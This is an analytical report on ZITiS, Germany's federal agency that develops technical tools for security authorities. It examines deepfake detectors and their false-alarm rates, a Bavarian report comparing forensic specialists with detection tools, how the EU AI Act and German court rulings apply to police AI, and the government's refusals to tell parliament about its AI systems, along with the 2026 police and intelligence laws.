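The team first interviewed 15 specialists from public administration, journalism, industry, security authorities and civil society. Specialists from all these fields rejected programs that only output "real" or "fake". They wanted probabilities, with the evidence behind them, to support their own judgement. The system therefore lists its modules' findings in a table and leaves the verdict to the user.

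For still images, the team trained neural networks on about 212,000 real and fake faces and tested them on another 20,000. The three tasks covered wholly synthetic faces, faces swapped into someone else's picture and faces generated from a text description. Accuracy, precision and recall were between 0.92 and 0.99. Versions the team designed to handle unfamiliar material better scored 0.85 to 0.92. The higher scores are probably due in part to peculiarities of the test data, so the lower range is the safer guide to performance on new fakes.

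As with criminal posts, even a detector with high scores would raise many false alarms if fakes were rare. If half the test images were fake, as the balanced data suggest, precision and recall of 0.92 imply a false positive rate of about 8 per cent. On a seized phone with 10,000 portraits, 100 of them fake, such a detector would find 92 of the fakes but also flag about 790 genuine pictures. Only about one in ten flagged pictures would be fake. Even with precision and recall of 0.99, only about half of the flagged pictures would be fake.

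Another module uses a vision-language model, which can describe in words what looks wrong with a picture. The team trained it on about 70,000 images in which they had altered the eyes, nose or mouth. For each image, the model produced several answers and learned from how each compared with their average. Jarvers and colleagues report that the model is sensitive to small changes, but give no scores.

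The system checks videos for a pulse. Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and a camera can pick this up. The system divides the forehead and cheeks into 14 zones and extracts the signal from each. In a generated face the pulse may be irregular or inconsistent, and a network learns to recognise the difference. But strong compression can remove these colour changes, so a missing pulse alone does not prove a forgery.

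A separate check transcribes the speech in a video and tests whether the lip movements fit the words. It is designed to catch real videos with a replaced soundtrack, which are easy to make and can do a lot of damage. According to the interviewees, such simple fakes are still more common in their work than sophisticated ones. Another example is a real photograph with a false caption. A search for generator traces would not reveal this, because the picture is genuine. The system therefore also retrieves context such as the author and time of publication, though the team's work on interpreting context is at an early stage.

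Watermarks and metadata are potentially the most direct evidence of where an image came from, but anyone can alter metadata, and social networks often remove it. Watermarks are harder to remove, but usually only the company behind the generator can verify them, and most of these companies charge for automated checks. The prototype can read metadata, but it supports only one watermark standard, an open one that few generators use so far.

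Nobody has yet tested the system in real work. The team plans a trial in public administration, where staff would use it to check suspicious material for disinformation.

### The ZITiS study of people and tools

The available information on ZITiS's own deepfake research comes from a letter that the Bavarian interior ministry wrote on 19 December 2025 to two members of the state parliament, who had asked what technical means the state's law enforcement authorities had for detecting deepfakes. The letter, *Straftaten, Diskriminierung und Sicherheitsvorfälle durch Künstliche Intelligenz in Bayern* (2025), states that, as far as the Bavarian police know, no tool can reliably detect deepfakes for long, because the technology changes almost daily. In trials for a ZITiS study, specialists who examined material by hand had a higher hit rate than the available tools. The state's criminal police office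 had no technical capacity of its own for this work.

The ministry does not say how many specialists took part, how much material they examined or whether it consisted of images, video or sound. It also does not name the tools or say when the trials took place. It is unclear whether ZITiS has published the study.

The most important omission is the number of false alarms. If "hit rate" means recall, it measures only the share of fakes detected, not how often genuine material is rejected. Suppose that specialists and a tool each examine 100 fakes and 100 genuine videos. The specialists detect 80 fakes but also reject 30 genuine videos, while the tool detects 70 fakes and rejects five genuine videos. The specialists have the higher hit rate, but the tool makes fewer mistakes overall, 35 against 50. The tool might well be the better choice for a court deciding whether a video is admissible.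 The real figures could favour the specialists on both measures.

The result seems to contradict research on ordinary viewers. Jarvers and colleagues conclude that human detection alone is not enough, citing a 2024 review in which people recognised deepfakes only 56 per cent of the time and a later experiment in which greater knowledge of synthetic media made no significant difference. But participants in such experiments usually have to judge by eye, whereas a forensic specialist may be able to go through a video frame by frame, examine the file and look for the original. The tools in the ZITiS trials may also have been tested on fakes from generators that were missing from their training data. MuDDi's detectors were scored on the developers' own test images, so their scores do not show that they would have beaten ZITiS's specialists.

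A fair comparison would test specialists and detectors on the same recent material, from generators the detectors had never seen, and count missed fakes and false alarms separately. It should also include specialists working with a detector. Jarvers and colleagues cite evidence that AI assistance and group work each improve people's performance, and the earlobe example suggests why specialists and detectors together might do better than either alone.

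The Bavarian answer supports only the conclusion that the tools in ZITiS's trials were not good enough to replace specialists. It does not show that an ordinary police officer would do better than a detector, and the conclusion may not hold for tools released since. The answer also cannot be used to work out how many alarms would be false in everyday police work. The Bavarian police could not say how many deepfake cases they had dealt with, because the crime statistics have no category for them.

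## Who checks the tools: law, secrecy and oversight, 2023 to 2026

The most important German court ruling on police data analysis is the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 16 February 2023. It concerned the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg, not ZITiS. Police in Hesse were searching and combining their databases thousands of times a year with hessenDATA, a platform based on software from the American company Palantir. Hamburg had a similar law but had not yet used it.

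The court accepted that police may have such programs, but struck down the clauses that let them analyse data to prevent serious crimes before there were enough signs of a specific threat. Hamburg's clause became void at once, while Hesse could keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest. The court found that combining data the police already hold further interferes with people's rights, because it can produce knowledge that no single file contains.

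The severity of this interference depends on the data and the method. Suppose detectives investigating burglaries search their case files for a suspect's name. If the program also draws on phone records, it brings in witnesses, victims and anyone who called them. If it starts without a suspect and ranks everyone in the data by how dangerous they seem, the intrusion is much greater, and so is the possible harm to anyone it ranks wrongly. The police may use the most intrusive forms only if facts point to a threat to especially important interests, such as life or liberty. Parliament may set a lower threshold for milder forms, but must then limit the data and methods by law.

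The court said that self-learning systems need special safeguards because it can become impossible to trace how they reach their results. The law must also guard against discrimination. Parliament may leave technical details to the authorities, provided they document and publish their general rules.

These legal limits bind lawmakers and police, but they also affect developers. If a program can rank people but the law allows only a search by name, someone has to switch the ranking off. It is easier to build such limits in from the start, and ZITiS would be responsible for doing so in its own tools.

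### The AI Act and a developer without powers

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses it. Public agencies can be providers even if they charge nothing. If ZITiS develops a program and supplies it to the BKA under ZITiS's name, ZITiS would therefore normally be the provider and the BKA the deployer. If the BKA commissioned the program and introduced it under its own name, it would be both. ZITiS could also become the provider of a company's high-risk product by modifying it substantially.

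For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, check the training data for bias, document the design, and ensure adequate accuracy and human oversight. The deployer must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs, and assign competent staff to supervise it. Police uses on the high-risk list include profiling people during an investigation, assessing the reliability of evidence, and assessing the risk that someone will offend. Remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, is also on the list.

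Many of the tools in ZITiS's field are harder to classify. A program that only transcribes calls is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's first draft of the law listed deepfake detection by police as high-risk, but the final version does not, so a detector is high-risk only if it falls under another heading, such as assessing evidence. A classifier that sorts individual posts, as in KISTRA, is a borderline case. If it combined everything one person had written into a profile, it would be high-risk.

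The act exempts systems used only for scientific research, and it also exempts development work before a system goes into service. That exemption ends when officers test a prototype under real conditions. Systems used exclusively for national security are also exempt, regardless of who develops them.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some practices, including collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database. It also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, apart from narrow exceptions that need a basis in national law. The act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing. High-risk systems for public authorities that are already in use must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them,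 so Left party members of the Bundestag were only partly right when they warned in 2024 that the act would leave everything already in use unregulated.

Outsiders will still see little, because police register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Germany was also late in deciding who would enforce the EU's AI Act. In questions the German government answered in November 2025, Left party members complained that there was still no government bill to name the authorities, although the EU deadline had passed in August.

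### One tool, two authorities

Suppose ZITiS develops a program and gives it to both the BKA and the BfV. The program uses public posts and seized chats to build a profile of a person, including their contacts, habits and political statements.

| | BKA | BfV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | High-risk, with duties for ZITiS and the BKA | Use for national security is exempt |
| Legal basis for use | Police law or criminal procedure | Intelligence law |
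| Possible result of an error | Questioning, a search or an arrest | Surveillance that the person may never notice |

The program also serves the police, so it is not exclusively for national security, and ZITiS would have to meet the provider's duties. The BfV would benefit from the testing but would have no duties of its own under the act. A separate version that ZITiS made only for the BfV would probably be exempt altogether, even if its code were almost identical.

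If BKA officers noticed that the program confuses people who share a common Turkish surname, ZITiS would have to correct the police version and inform the BKA. The AI Act would not oblige it to fix a separate BfV version, though it would have good reason to. Errors are also more likely to be discovered in the police version, because a suspect's lawyer can challenge the evidence in court, whereas intelligence files seldom reach court.

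### Decree or statute

The dispute over ZITiS's legal basis is about whether a ministerial decree is enough for an agency with this much influence. The Interior Ministry holds that ZITiS has no powers over citizens and needs no statute. The ministry can set up such an agency, assign its tasks and supervise it, while the laws governing the BKA, the Federal Police and the BfV regulate any use of the tools.

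Critics reply that parliament should decide what ZITiS may develop and who checks it. A decree can give an agency tasks, but it cannot authorise interference with fundamental rights. The ministry's argument is fairly convincing as long as ZITiS works on algorithms or public test data. It is weaker when a developer needs real chats or photographs to train a program, because processing personal data is itself an interference. General data protection law allows public bodies to do some of this, but it was not written for an agency that develops tools for both police and intelligence services.

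The federal data protection commissioner supervises how ZITiS handles personal data, whether or not ZITiS has a founding statute. In a consultation on AI in policing in 2021 and 2022, the commissioner's office argued that supervisors must be able to inspect such systems fully. The Bundestag's secret oversight panel is responsible for the federal intelligence services, which do not include ZITiS.

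In 2021 the incoming coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats promised to give ZITiS a statutory basis. The coalition collapsed in November 2024 without doing so, and as of December 2026 the agency's legal basis still appears to be the 2017 decree.

### What parliament can learn

Members of the Bundestag can put written questions to the government, and the Left has repeatedly used this right to ask about AI. Its members asked what problem each system solved, what data it used, who had developed it, how the authorities had assessed its risks and whether anyone had evaluated it. By the party's count, the answers showed more than 100 AI applications in the federal administration in early 2023 and more than 200 in 2024.

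The government withheld most of this information about the security authorities in both July 2024 and November 2025. It normally has alternatives to withholding information. In 2024, for example, it classified some answers at the lowest level of secrecy and deposited them in parliament for authorised readers. But it refused to give most details about the police and intelligence services even in classified form, relying on Constitutional Court case law that it need not disclose evidently secret information.

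Most of the Bundesregierung's reasons for secrecy concern the intelligence services. It argued that an adversary who knew where the services bought data could falsify the data before the purchase and so distort the AI's results. The adversary could also approach a manufacturer's staff, plant its own people there or attack the company's systems. Evaluations could reveal whom the services were watching, and outside evaluators might become targets for spies. The government considered even a service's use or development of a particular technology too sensitive to disclose to a small circle of readers.

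These are serious risks, but they do not justify every refusal equally. Naming a data supplier could directly help an adversary. It is much less obvious how an adversary could exploit knowing that a program's false positive rate is twice as high for women as for men. The case for secrecy about the police is also weaker. In 2025 the government argued briefly that information about their capabilities and products could hamper or defeat investigations. That may be true of a tool for opening phones. It is less convincing for a transcription program, which criminals would already expect the police to have, and it does not explain why members of parliament may not learn, under secrecy, whether anyone has tested the program.

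The Left members had made the opposing case in their questions. They argued that AI regularly reinforces discrimination against already disadvantaged groups, naming women, Black people, queer people and people with disabilities. They wrote that an authority should therefore weigh risks and benefits before using a system and consider less intrusive alternatives, and that trust in state institutions declines without transparency. They had no evidence that a particular ZITiS tool discriminated, but the government's policy would have made such evidence very hard to obtain.

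The members also asked in 2024 how often the government had briefed parliamentary committees on the security authorities' AI. The government replied that it reports continuously and when there is occasion to, but gave no number and named no committee. Committee members may know more than the public, but outsiders can't tell how much more. Information sometimes comes out in other ways, such as when a Bavarian ministry mentioned the deepfake study to state legislators.

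### ABOS and the federal AI register

ABOS, a planned federal body for assessing algorithms used by police and other security organisations, could fill part of this gap. Its staff could examine secret tools without publishing their weaknesses. In November 2025, more than eight years after ZITiS was founded, the government had still not finished setting up ABOS.

ZITiS's role is unclear. The agency has specialists who understand the technology and are cleared to see secret material, and few such people work elsewhere. But they would not be independent if they assessed programs their colleagues had developed. ABOS would also need test data that the developers had not seen, and the authority to stop investigators from using a tool that failed the assessment.

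A register is a simpler form of oversight. The Left members pointed to the Netherlands, which has had a national AI register since 2022. The German federal administration now lists AI applications on the online platform Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"). This helps with ordinary administrative software, but a public list is unlikely to include tools that the government will not describe to members of parliament even in confidence. Even a short entry with a tool's general purpose, last test date and responsible authority would give outsiders more information than they have now.

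### The laws of 2026

The government began expanding the authorities' powers while these checks were still incomplete. In *KI für alle*, an article for the civil liberties journal CILIP, Jennissen (2026) describes the broad use of AI as the defining feature of a wave of new federal and state police laws. He fears these laws will turn the internet into a police database.

| Legislation | Latest confirmed step by December 2026 |
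|---|---|
| Federal Police Act | Passed by the Bundestag in September, with the Bundesrat's approval |
| Three bills on digital investigative powers | Committee hearing on 21 September |
| Intelligence reform | Passed by the Bundestag on 13 November |

The new powers in the Federal Police Act include matching biometric data in real time, checking people without a specific reason and using AI, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). A mishap in the July vote delayed the bill. The final vote followed on 25 September without a debate, as Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) announced. *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, from the news site inFranken, reports that the bill received the required absolute majority this time and that the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, also approved it.

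The Federal Police may use biometric recognition on video footage in cases of special danger. Even a low false match rate would produce many false alarms at a busy railway station, as it would in searches of a voice database. If the rate were higher for one ethnic group, its members would have to identify themselves to the police more often. The Federal Police is one of ZITiS's main users, so the act could bring the agency new work, though the software supplier is not known.

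**Data analysis and training.** The Interior Ministry's first drafts, from summer 2025, would have allowed the BKA and the Federal Police to use AI in investigations and to train it with real data. The coalition had agreed to permit automated data analysis for certain purposes. dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026) reported that the Bundestag was due to debate the proposals for the first time on 8 July 2026. By then they also covered prosecutors. The Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) reported that experts' views on the three bills at the interior committee's September hearing ranged from approval, sometimes with requested changes, to complete rejection.

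There is a good practical argument for training with real data. Programs trained on invented or borrowed examples often do badly on the slang, poor recordings and blurred pictures in actual cases. A shortage of images was one reason KISTRA's developers did not extend their swastika classifier to other banned symbols. Better training data could reduce false alarms, and so put fewer innocent people under suspicion.

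Police files also contain information on victims, witnesses and people whom the police wrongly suspected. Someone who reported a burglary did not expect the report to become training material. The files also reflect where officers have looked for crime. If they stopped young men in one district especially often, a program may learn to treat that district as suspicious and direct officers back there through its alerts. A trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so deleting the original file may not completely remove a person's data.

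The effect on ZITiS depends largely on whether the final law lets the BKA and the Federal Police pass such data to an outside developer. If it does, ZITiS could train programs on material it has no power to collect itself, which would greatly strengthen the case for a founding statute. Otherwise, ZITiS might have to send its code to the BKA and let the BKA do the training.

The Bundestag passed a reform of the law on the intelligence services BfV and BND by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. The Bundestag's record of the vote, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), shows that all the votes in favour came from the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats. The AfD and the Left voted against, and most Greens abstained. Before the law could take effect, the Bundesrat still had to consider it and the federal president had to sign it. The states had already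 asked for changes to the bill, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesrat fordert Änderungen am Nachrichtendienst-Gesetz* (2026).

The government argues that Germany faces terrorism, extremism and hybrid attacks by foreign powers, and has relied on its partners for too long. Hausding's *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (2026) reports that Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt defended the plan at the first reading in September, saying he wanted the services to avert attacks as well as gather information about them. He gave the example of the BfV defusing or exchanging explosives before a planned bombing. Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, said the reform would also strengthen oversight by transferring it to the Independent Control Council, and would increase parliament's control.

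The opposition parties raised different objections. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens agreed that the services needed to become more effective but called the plans for domestic intelligence excessive. Clara Bünger of the Left said the BfV would gain police powers while oversight became worse, ending the separation of police and intelligence services that Germany introduced after the Nazi dictatorship. The AfD's Gottfried Curio also warned of a secret police.

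Shortly before the vote, the coalition agreed on almost 100 pages of amendments. Experts and civil society groups had called the original bill unconstitutional. In *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, an article for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Leisegang and Biselli (2026) acknowledge some improvements, such as better protection for people bound by professional secrecy, but still expect the reform to end up before the Constitutional Court.

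The bill would have given the BfV access to all the Federal Police's surveillance cameras, but the coalition amended it to limit access to particular installations. The Federal Police also may not give the BfV access to its biometric recognition. That does not settle whether the BfV could run its own recognition software, perhaps from ZITiS, on the footage.

Another amendment allows the BfV to investigate organised crime that supports anti-constitutional activities. Leisegang and Biselli point out that general experience that such support is common may be enough to justify an investigation, without concrete evidence about the group in question. The BfV would then be searching for a few supporters among many more people, so most of a program's alerts could well be false.

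Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) make the sharpest criticism of the AI provisions in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, an analysis on the legal site Verfassungsblog. They argue that lawmakers treated a sense of urgency as a "magic formula" that released them from established requirements for responsible state decision-making. The reform also sets different limits for the two services, which they find hard to understand because they think the BfV deserves stronger control. Of the two services, the BfV is the one ZITiS was set up to serve.
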